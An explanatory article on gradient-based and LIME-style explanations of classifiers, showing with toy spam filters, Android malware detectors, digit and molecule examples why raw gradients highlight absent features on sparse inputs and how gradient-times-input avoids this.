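# Gradient-times-input explanations of classifiers, and why raw gradients mislead on sparse inputs

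## Classifiers, gradients and sparse inputs

Gradient-times-input explains a single decision of a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort inputs into classes. It scores how much each feature of the input, such as a word in an email or a permission of a phone app, counted in the decision. The score is the gradient for that feature, which is the rate at which the classifier's output changes with the feature, multiplied by the feature's value. An older method uses the gradients alone. The difference matters most for sparse inputs, in which nearly every feature is zero, because the largest gradients there often belong to features the input does not contain.

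### From numbers to a decision

A classifier works on numbers, so its designers turn each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers with one entry per feature in a fixed order. In *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018) set an entry to 1 if a particular string, such as the name of a permission, occurs in an app's files, and to 0 otherwise. For text, an entry is often the number of times a word occurs.

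From the vector x the classifier computes a single number, the score f(x), and the decision depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. The simplest kind is the linear classifier:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature's value and adding up the results. The constant b, called the bias, shifts the total up or down. Training finds a w and a b that separate the classes well. Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, classifies an app as malware if f(x) ≥ 0 and as benign otherwise.

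A toy spam filter has a five-word vocabulary, a bias of −1 and a threshold of zero. It receives an email containing "prize" once, "meeting" once and "invoice" twice.

| Word | Weight | Count in the email | Weight × count |
|---|---|---|---|
| lottery | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| agenda | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| prize | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| meeting | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| invoice | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 1.5. The bias lowers the score to 0.5, so the email narrowly qualifies for the spam folder.

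### Slopes

The gradient of the score f(x) is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is how fast the score rises or falls as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w. One more "prize" adds 2.0 to the score of any email, whatever else is in it, so every email has the same gradient. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a main reason why people regard linear models as interpretable.

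Curved classifiers, neural networks among them, are less convenient. Suppose that x₁ is 1 if an app can read the user's contacts, that x₂ is 1 if it can send text messages, and that the score is

f(x) = 3·x₁·x₂ − 1

Either permission alone leaves the score at −1, while both together raise it to 2. The slope for x₁ is now 3·x₂, which depends on the app. An app with both permissions has the gradient (3, 3), and an app with neither has (0, 0). An app that can read contacts but not send messages has (0, 3), so the slope is zero for the permission it has and 3 for the one it lacks.

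So the gradient of a curved classifier varies from input to input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), an early work that uses the gradient itself as the explanation, describes it as a vector field that changes continuously from point to point. Close to a given input, the classifier behaves almost like a linear one with the gradient as its weights. This approximation may not hold further away, and when features can only be 0 or 1, even the smallest possible change is a full step. For example, the gradient at the app with neither permission is zero for every feature, yet adding both permissions changes the app's classification from benign to malicious.

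Some classifiers have no useful gradient. The score of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, is flat except where it jumps. The usual solution is to explain a surrogate model instead, a second model that imitates the classifier. *Surrogate Models*, a catalogue page from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a surrogate as a more interpretable model built to approximate either the whole classifier or its behaviour around one input. Melis and colleagues use a surrogate that is no easier to interpret than the original, but is smooth and therefore has a gradient.

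### Inputs that are mostly zeros

A sparse input is a feature vector whose entries are nearly all zero. A feature is present in the input if its entry is non-zero, and absent otherwise.

Text is the standard example of sparse input. *Feature extraction*, from the manual for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a collection of 10,000 short texts, such as emails, with a total vocabulary of about 100,000 words. Each text uses between 100 and 1,000 of those words, so its vector is 99% to 99.9% zeros. The library normally stores only the words present and their counts. This doesn't save space for the gradient, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary.

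App permissions form a smaller but similarly sparse input. Pew Research Center (2015) found 235 different permissions in Google's app store, but the average app required only five, or about 2% of them. Its *Google App Permissions Basics*, which covers 1,041,336 apps, reports that no app had more than 127 permissions and that nearly 100,000 had none, so their permission vectors are all zeros. Business software follows the same pattern. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) reports more than 300 permissions across 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365. One permission appears in 48% of the apps, but many appear in only a small fraction.

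One-hot encoding also produces zeros, because it turns a choice among k options into k entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. In scikit-learn's example the options are Dubai, London and San Francisco, and a measurement from London becomes 0, 1, 0. With ten thousand cities, the vector would be extremely sparse. An email without "lottery" could have included the word along with everything else, but a measurement from London has a zero for Dubai because it has a 1 for London. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* points out that a linear weight assumes all other features remain constant, and the same is true of any slope. The slope for Dubai therefore describes a measurement taken in London and Dubai at once.

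### Sensitivity and contribution

Someone who asks why a feature mattered may want to know how the score would respond to a small change in it. That is the feature's sensitivity. Or they may want to know how much of this particular score came from the feature, which is its contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a small financial model. It predicts a saver's capital in ten years, C, from the sums x₁ and x₂ in two investments:

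C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Let the saver put $20,000 into the first investment and $500 into the second. The prediction is $21,000 + $5,000 = $26,000. If the saver has a dollar to spare, it should go into the second investment, where the slope is almost ten times as steep. But if the saver wonders where the $26,000 came from, the first investment accounts for more than four fifths of it. The ranking by sensitivity is the reverse of the ranking by contribution, and both are correct. (Ancona and colleagues use holdings of $100,000 and $1,000, with the same reversal. They print the second contribution as $1,000, a slip for $10,000.)

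Now suppose a saver has $20,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second. The second still has a slope of 10, so it is still the best place for the next dollar, but it contributes nothing to the $21,000.

The literature's terminology is inconsistent. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, note that authors use attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. Relevance is perhaps the safest word for the number that an explanation method gives a feature for one decision, whatever that number measures. "Local" and "global" are more confusing. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity a local attribution and contribution a global one. Most other authors, including Nielsen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model as a whole. In this second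 sense, both answers to the saver are local.

Nielsen and colleagues also write that the parameters of a linear model represent the contributions of its features. The saver's case is evidence against that, and so is an example from Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*. A regression predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times its top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 times its length in metres, plus 0.063 times its engine displacement in cubic centimetres, minus 206.9. Displacement has the smallest coefficient, yet a two-litre engine adds 126 horsepower to the prediction. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but measuring it in centimetres shrinks the coefficient to 0.1313 without changing the predictions. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value removes this dependence on units.

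It is odd to measure the effect of a car's length from zero, because no car has zero length, whereas a saver can hold zero dollars. Every contribution is measured against some reference input, also known as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a kind of neutral input, such as a blank image or a vector of zeros. Rousseeuw uses the average case instead and multiplies each feature's slope by the difference between its value and the average. In his model of fuel consumption, the weight of a 2,000 kg car contributes about 0.005 gallons per mile relative to the average weight of 1,562 kg.

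For sparse inputs, the choice of reference determines whether an absent feature can contribute to the explanation. Suppose that a permission has a weight of 2 and that 48% of apps request it. With a reference of all zeros, an absent feature always contributes zero, in this case 2 × (0 − 0) = 0. With the average app as the reference, the permission's absence contributes 2 × (0 − 0.48) = −0.96, which is nearly as large in magnitude as the +1.04 it contributes when present. If only 1% of apps requested the permission, its absence would contribute just −0.02. An average reference therefore gives weight to the absence of common features but almost none to the absence of rare ones. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on explaining image classifiers, warns that the choice of reference has a big effect on the explanation.

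*Completeness* requires the contributions to add up to the score of the input minus the score of the reference input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, once the reference is fixed, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common requirements must give exactly gradient-times-input on a linear model. On a smooth curved model, such a method gives gradient-times-input plus a remainder, which can be larger the more the model curves.

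Contributions can also mislead, because they tend to favor features with large values. *Beyond Attention* (2026) examines a neural network that distinguishes patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut bacteria. It calculates contributions with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along the path from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. A species can rank near the top simply because its abundance is far from the reference. The study therefore lists the averaged gradients separately, so that readers can still see a scarce species with a strong effect per unit. This seems the right approach, since neither list can replace the other.

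L1 normalisation makes relevances comparable between inputs. It divides each relevance by the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the relevances in the input. In the toy email, "prize", "meeting" and "invoice" contribute 2.0, −1.5 and 1.0, so the l1 norm is 4.5 and their shares are 44%, −33% and 22%. The minus sign marks evidence against spam, and the absolute values of the shares add up to 100%.

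### Slopes for absent features

In the toy email example, "lottery" has the steepest slope of the five words and "agenda" has the second steepest, but neither word is in the email.

Those slopes are correct. Adding "agenda" once would have lowered the score from 0.5 to −2.0 and put the message in the inbox, which is useful for a spammer to know. Ancona and colleagues describe finding small input changes that overturn a decision as a practical use of sensitivity. The absence of "agenda" could be called a reason the filter caught the email, but so could the absence of every other word with a negative weight large enough to tip the score, and a real vocabulary may contain thousands of those. A recipient who wonders why the message went to spam wants to know about "prize", which the message does contain.

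With a realistic vocabulary, the words present in an email rarely appear near the top of the ranking. Suppose the filter has 100,000 words and the email uses 1,000 of them. If the size of a word's slope were unrelated to whether the word occurs in the email, a list of the ten steepest slopes would contain 0.1 present words on average, and about nine in ten such lists would contain none. Real slopes are not independent of the input in this way, so the exact figures will differ, but absent words still outnumber present ones 99 to 1.

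Melis and colleagues describe the same problem with Android apps. They point out that when the data is sparse, ranking features by the absolute value of the gradient brings up many features that the app does not have. An analyst asking why the detector flagged an app would see permissions the app never requested and code it does not contain.

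## Digits and molecules: the gradient itself as the explanation

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, uses the raw gradient as the explanation, and its main application is drug discovery. Designing a drug involves adding chemical groups to a molecule and removing others, and the gradient for a group the molecule lacks roughly predicts the effect of adding it. A chemist may therefore want gradients for absent features, even though they are a nuisance to someone asking why a detector flagged an app.

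### The explanation vector

For a classifier with two classes, Baehrens and colleagues take p(x), the probability that the input belongs to the positive class, and define the explanation vector of an input x₀ as the gradient of p at that point:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The sign of a gradient entry gives the direction of the feature's effect, and its absolute value gives the strength. With more than two classes, the explanation is the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its assigned class, so a positive entry means that more of the feature would weaken the decision.

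Inputs of the same class can have opposite explanations. In a small test, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species by petal and sepal size. The explanation vectors for the other two species pointed in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single list of important features for the whole dataset would have included petal size but not shown this reversal.

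Many classifiers don't output a probability. A support vector machine, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples, has a score with a gradient, but in the version used here the score falls back towards zero far from the data. Beyond the outermost positive examples, the slope therefore has the wrong sign. Baehrens and colleagues get around this with a surrogate model, the Parzen-window classifier. It places a bell-shaped bump of width σ on every training example and labels the example with whatever class the original classifier gives it. The estimated probability of class c at a point x is the share of the total bump height there that comes from examples labelled c:

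p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over examples labelled c / Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all examples, where k(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2σ²)

σ is chosen so that the imitation disagrees with the original classifier on as few test inputs as possible. The imitation uses only the labels the original classifier assigns, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, however differently they work inside.

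The paper prints a long formula for the gradient of this imitation, but its terms collect into something simpler:

slope towards the other class = p̂(1 − p̂)/σ² × (m_other − m_own)

Here p̂ is the estimated probability of the assigned class. The vectors m_own and m_other are averages of the examples inside and outside that class, with examples near the input counting for more. The explanation is a scaled difference between these two averages. The input's feature values affect only the weights and the scale. If the other class usually has a feature and the assigned class usually doesn't, that feature gets a large relevance even when the input lacks it.

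### Twos and eights

Baehrens and colleagues tried this on scanned handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 features per image. They trained a support vector machine on 47 "twos" and 53 "eights". It misclassified none of these and 5% of another 100 digits. The Parzen-window imitation disagreed with the support vector machine on only 2% of the test digits.

For several "twos", the gradient marked the missing strokes that would complete an "eight". The authors count this as a good explanation, since the classifier chose "two" because those strokes were missing. In other cases the gradient also marked existing ink that would have to be removed. To make the vectors easier to read, the authors moved each digit in equal steps along its own vector and looked at the results. Some "twos" turned into plausible "eights", but some "eights" never became "twos", and the vectors were fainter on the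 test digits. These findings rest on the authors' reading of a few rows of pictures, without any measure of how good an explanation was.

Absent features are easy to accept as an explanation in the digit example, probably because the missing pixels are adjacent and form a stroke that anyone can recognise, whereas a hundred missing permissions form no recognisable shape. It also helps that there is only one other class to compare with.

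### Toxic substructures

The chemical test concerns mutagenicity, the ability of a compound to cause mutations in DNA, which is a reason to reject a candidate drug. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by counts of 142 substructures, small arrangements of atoms that recur across molecules. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds and calculated explanation vectors for the remaining 4,512. This classifier outputs a probability, so they didn't need a second model to approximate it.

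Chemists already knew ten of the substructures as toxicophores, which tend to make a compound mutagenic, and five as detoxicophores, which counteract certain toxicophores. The classifier received neither list. In a ranking of all 142 substructures by average slope, nine of the ten toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, came 81st, which the paper attributes to a lack of training compounds containing it. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean rank for five substructures, 140.

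This is good evidence that the classifier had learned real chemistry. It is weaker evidence for the value of explaining decisions one at a time, because averaging over thousands of compounds discards what is particular to each, and the weights of a linear model might have given a similar list. The steroids are better evidence for that. Epoxide, a small ring containing oxygen, is a toxicophore, and almost all non-steroids containing it had positive slopes for it, while almost all steroids containing it had slopes just below zero. This agrees with a 1983 report by toxicologists that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, an exception that no global ranking of substructures could have shown.

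The average slopes cover every test compound, including the many that lack the substructure in question. Multiplying each slope by the raw count would have given zero for all of those compounds. But the counts had been standardised by subtracting each substructure's average and dividing by its spread, so a count of zero became a negative number. Multiplying by the standardised values would have measured contributions relative to the average compound, and absent substructures would have kept some relevance.

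A chemist considering one modification can run the classifier on the modified molecule, which avoids the gradient's treatment of a whole added group as a tiny step. The gradient is more useful when the chemist hasn't yet chosen among the 142 substructures.

### Zero slopes and wrong directions

Baehrens and colleagues describe several cases where the gradient fails. At a peak of the probability, every slope is zero. Their example has three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from its neighbours. Horizontal position alone decides the class, yet the explanation for the centre of the middle cluster is a vector of zeros. Second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes, still identify the horizontal direction there, but they are also zero if the probability is flat over a whole region. Neural networks have a similar problem when they saturate, meaning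 further evidence no longer raises the score. Wider bumps in the Parzen-window imitation can give a nonzero slope across a flat region, but bumps that are too wide make some of the vectors point the wrong way.

Far from the training data, a Gaussian process classifier returns to a probability of 0.5. For an input on the outskirts of the negative class, the positive-class probability therefore rises as the input moves away from the data, and the explanation vector points away from all known examples, including positive ones. The authors consider this harmless because such vectors are extremely short. But l1 normalisation rescales every vector to the same total, so an analyst who sees only the shares cannot tell which vectors were short.

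### Slopes in the empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that features with larger slopes, regardless of sign, matter more to the decision. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest slopes, and others on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. On two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the networks trained on the smallest-slope pixels predicted better whenever less than about 40% of each image was kept. Because a retrained network may rely on different pixels from the original, they also built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was.

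Each image in this dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always holds the same square with diagonal lines through it. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, their gradients highlighted both the digit and the null block.

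Shah and colleagues propose feature leakage as the explanation. The digit can appear in either position, so the network must respond to strokes in both. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient in the top block measures how the score would change if a stroke appeared there, and the network has learned from other images to react strongly to such strokes. To check this, they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients then marked only the digit.

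A stripped-down version makes the mechanism easy to follow. Each input has ten features. One of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign gives the class, and the other nine features are zero. This classifier is always right:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its slopes are 1 for all five features in every input, although only one of the five is present. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution of this kind that is optimal in the sense of having the widest margin between the classes. The slopes in that solution are equally large wherever the signal could have been and zero elsewhere. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten features, it behaved the same way.

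These ten features are a sparse input, and gradient-times-input would explain the decision perfectly because it leaves only the feature that is present. It would not work on BlockMNIST, because the lines of the square in the null block are non-zero pixels, so any gradient that leaks onto them remains after the multiplication. Shah and colleagues found leakage in five other methods, including Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the input.

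They concede that it seems natural in hindsight for the gradient to reflect possible changes to the null block, but they object that a person looking at the explanation would conclude that the square had mattered. Baehrens and colleagues welcomed much the same behaviour in their "twos", where adding the marked strokes makes an "eight", which the classifier could well encounter. Adding a digit to the null block would instead make an image with two digits, and BlockMNIST contains no such images.

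### Is the gradient at fault, or the network?

Leakage largely disappeared when Shah and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it. They left open why this works. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and an ordinary network may react in any way to changes that make an image unrealistic. They prove that, for very small random noise, the gradient stays close to the directions that keep the image realistic exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to noise in the other directions. They also prove that an ideal classifier, one that knew the true class probabilities, would have slopes only on the parts of the image that carry information about the class. On this account,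 leakage is a flaw of the trained network that the gradient correctly reflects. Srinivas and colleagues note that ordinary handwritten digits have no uninformative part. Slopes on the missing strokes of a "two" are therefore still possible.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, also blame the network and modify it. Their procedure alternates between finding the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output and retraining the network to keep its output the same when the other pixels are erased. They tested it on digits surrounded by noise and smaller decoy digits. The overlap between the marked pixels and the true digit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.117 for the raw gradient of the original network and 0.461 for their procedure. We can't tell from this comparison how much the gradient itself improved, because the explanation method changed along with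 the network. The retrained network is also a surrogate for the original, although the two agreed on 99.6% of predictions.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured leakage in BlockMNIST as the overall size of the relevances that Integrated Gradients assigns to the null block. They compared several training methods, including one with their own penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in the network's outputs for all classes together.

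| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% |
| Adversarial, one-step changes | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% |
| Adversarial, many-step changes | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% |
| Penalty of Yang and colleagues | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% |

The penalty on large gradients made the network harder to attack but barely reduced leakage, so robustness to attacks is not enough to ensure low leakage. The paper's own penalty gives the lowest leakage, but many-step adversarial training comes very close and loses almost no accuracy. The leakage measure is crude because it is an absolute size rather than a share of all relevance, so a network with smaller scores can do well on it without ignoring the null block any better.

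*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still finds the problem in an ordinary network, which has 99.17% accuracy and a leakage of 3.597. Editing the network with a single cleaned-up image lowers the leakage markedly.

### Absence as a reason

People often give absences as reasons. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor may settle on flu because the patient has no sputum or chills. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Explanations based on the Missing* and take their term for such telling absences, pertinent negatives, from medicine. They argue that an explanation should include them alongside the pertinent positives, a minimal set of present features that is enough for the same classification.

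To find a pertinent negative, they search for the smallest addition δ to the input x₀ that changes its class. The search minimises

c·L(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

L is large while the original class still scores highest, and the next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, so the last term penalises results that look unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

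This is much more selective than a list of slopes. In the toy spam filter, "agenda" is a pertinent negative, but "lottery" is not, even though its slope is steeper, because adding it would only have made the email look more like spam. Checking the sign of the slope is enough to rule out "lottery". Requiring the added word to change the decision also rules out the many words that would make too little difference.

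On handwritten digits, the method explained a "3" partly by the absence of a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made it a "5". A second test used a company's invoices, which a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. One was rated low risk because the vendor was registered, had a business identification number and was not in a high-risk country. Experts judged the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives (absent features) and 90.3% of the pertinent positives (present features). Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of invoices, so the figures presumably average several experts' verdicts. Two rival methods scored 86.6% and 88.2% on present features, a gap of only one or two invoices, and did not provide comparable explanations based on absent features. The experts' approval shows that absent features can be acceptable reasons,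 but not that they were the best reasons available.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when classes are similar, as with flu and pneumonia. A microwave and an aeroplane would have so many pertinent negatives between them that the list would overwhelm the reader. The same could happen in a spam filter with a realistic vocabulary.

Later papers study how to find absences in images, where an absent object has no entry of its own in the feature vector. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) includes a synthetic dataset in which the class depends on the absence of a feature. Methods located the decisive region better when they compared each image with a counterpart from another class than when they used one image alone. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, object that Dhurandhar and colleagues equate absence with black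 pixels, which works for white digits on a black background but not for photographs, where black can be part of an object. By their own definition, a network unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the unit's activation.

To fix this, they explain a class using images of *other* classes. If the lack of a spaniel's snout counts towards "Irish setter", the snout should receive negative relevance for "Irish setter" in a picture of a spaniel. To check that such effects are common, they pasted small patches into the images that activated each unit most. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with one chosen to suppress the unit. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, a more recent design, where the activation fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with a suppressing patch.

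Overlooking absences can also leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions after adding a coloured patch to every benign one. A standard correction penalises the network for giving the patch relevance towards "benign", but the corrected network still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. It recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they had the patch. Also penalising the patch's relevance towards "malignant" raised this to 43%, about half the 88% it achieved on malignant lesions without a patch.

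## Text: a linear model fitted around one document

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but a word is either in a review or not. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead deletes whole words and fits a linear surrogate model to the classifier's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a method for any classifier, including those without a gradient.

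### From deleted words to weights

To explain one decision, LIME makes several thousand copies of the document. For each copy, it draws a random number, deletes that many randomly chosen words and runs the classifier on what is left. Copies closer to the original get larger weights. LIME then fits a linear model g, which predicts the classifier's output from a list z′ of ones and zeros marking which words remain. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

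Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the probability the classifier gives for copy z, π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original document, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME first picks K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the coefficients of those words by least squares.

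Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the whole review is "Not bad". There are only four possible copies. The closeness values below use the LIME software's default formula, as described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020).

| Copy | Probability of "positive" | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.70 | 1 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.50 |
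| bad | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

The empty copy counts for almost nothing, so the fit only has to match the other three, which it can do exactly:

g = −0.2 + 0.6·not + 0.3·bad

"Bad" gets a positive coefficient because deleting it from "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.40.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

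### Why absent words get no weight

For text, LIME draws its copies only from the non-zero entries of the document. "Terrible" is not in "Not bad", so it is in none of the copies, and g has no coefficient for it. An absent word therefore gets no relevance, even if the classifier's gradient for it is large.

For a linear classifier on word counts, the result is gradient-times-input. Deleting a word sets its count to zero, so the score of any copy is

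f(z) = b + Σ (wⱼxⱼ)·z′ⱼ

This is already a linear function of the ones and zeros, and the regression recovers wⱼxⱼ for each word if K is large enough to include them all. In the toy spam filter, LIME would return 2.0 for "prize", −1.5 for "meeting" and 1.0 for "invoice".

Mardaoui and Garreau prove a version of this for TF-IDF, a common encoding that multiplies a word's frequency in the document by a measure of its rarity elsewhere. They find that LIME's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the classifier and its TF-IDF value. The extra factor appears because the encoding rescales every document to the same length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The proof assumes that all copies count equally and that no single word dominates, but the prediction closely matched 100 runs of LIME with default settings on a document with 29 distinct words.

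The two methods can also agree on a nonlinear classifier. The function 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.7·not·bad gives all four probabilities in the table. At "not bad", its slopes are 0.6 for "not" and 0.3 for "bad", the same as LIME's coefficients.

LIME does not reveal when a decision depends on a word's absence. Suppose a filter sends every email to spam unless it contains "agenda". If an email lacks the word, so does every copy LIME makes of it. The filter marks them all as spam, so LIME gives every word a coefficient of zero.

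In the opening illustration of Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier diagnoses flu, and the explanation lists "no fatigue" as evidence against it. This works if "no fatigue" is a separate feature with the value 1 when the patient is not tired. The text version of LIME has no features that take the value 1 when a word is absent.

### Sampling that adds features

Melis and colleagues directed their complaint about absent features at both gradients and linear approximations around the input. It holds for the raw gradient and for linear models fitted to samples in which absent features can appear, but not for LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for text.

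Such sampling is common outside text. According to its documentation, ELI5, a Python library for explaining classifiers, generates samples for text by removing random words. For arbitrary data it uses kernel density estimation, which draws new inputs from a smoothed version of a dataset and so can turn a zero into a nonzero value. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes LIME itself as setting some of the input's values at random, whether or not those features are present.

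Fan and colleagues compare five explanations of one Android app that a classifier had flagged as malware. Two of the methods, Anchor and LORE, produce rules, and many of the conditions in these rules require something to be absent. Anchor's rule has seven conditions, five of which require that the app does *not* make a particular code call. One of those five calls reads the size of the display. LEMNA, a method that fits a mixture of linear models around the input, lists the same call among its top five features, with a weight of +0.2154. Anchor's conditions have to be true of the app it explains, so LEMNA seems to have given a large weight to a call that the app doesn't make. Melis and colleagues warned about this, although one app can't show how common it is.

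### A test with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose important features they knew. They represented 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as sparse word vectors, then trained on 1,600 of each and tested on the other 400. They restricted a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) and a decision tree to at most ten features for any review. Each explanation method named up to ten words per review, and its recall was the share of the truly important features that it named.

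LIME was compared with three other methods. The first was the Parzen-window gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which selected the ten features with the largest absolute gradients. The second was a greedy procedure that repeatedly removed the word that contributed most until the prediction changed, and the third picked words at random.

LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. The Parzen gradient had low recall overall. Greedy removal did about as well as the gradient on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often doesn't change the prediction.

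The gradient's top ten may have missed the right words because absent words took their places. Ribeiro and colleagues instead blame the difficulty of imitating a text classifier with so many features, and the test can't separate the two causes. Taking the gradient directly from the logistic regression would have avoided the imitation.

The test was also easy. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, reran it with the original code and found that the average review had only two or three truly important features, or about 1.5 for the decision tree. A method with ten guesses could therefore make several wrong ones and still find every important feature. In the rerun, SHAP (a related method described below) found every important feature of the logistic regression, while LIME did best on the decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues had left out a set of kitchen-product reviews because the results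 were similar, but Maas found that the Parzen gradient beat LIME on those reviews for logistic regression. Recall fell when Maas allowed the logistic regression more features, which raised the average number of important ones per review to between seven and ten.

The test also doesn't reward a method for identifying missing words that affect a prediction. A decision tree can easily base a decision on a missing word. But LIME selects only words that are present, and it recovered over 90% of the features counted as important, so nearly all of those features must have been present in the reviews.

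In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if removing those features didn't change it. A simulated user had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy from its explanation alone. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for these judgments on four classifiers of book reviews.

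| Explanation | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Greedy | 53.7 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| Parzen gradient | 84.0 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| LIME | 96.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The gradient comes much closer to LIME here, and on the random forest the gap is only two points. The bottom two methods were at a disadvantage because they don't assign each feature a relevance that the user could subtract. The user therefore distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature. A quarter of the features were untrustworthy, so a random set of ten would contain none of them only about 6% of the time.

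### Missingness

LIME's explanation is a constant plus one number for each present word. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods have this form and proposed three properties that such a method should satisfy. Local accuracy is essentially completeness under another name. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its relevance must not fall. Missingness concerns absent features:

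x′ᵢ = 0 ⇒ φᵢ = 0

Here x′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is its relevance.

If a missing feature is defined as one whose value is zero, gradient-times-input always satisfies missingness, because any slope times zero is zero. The raw gradient violates missingness whenever an absent feature has a non-zero slope, as "lottery" does in the toy email.

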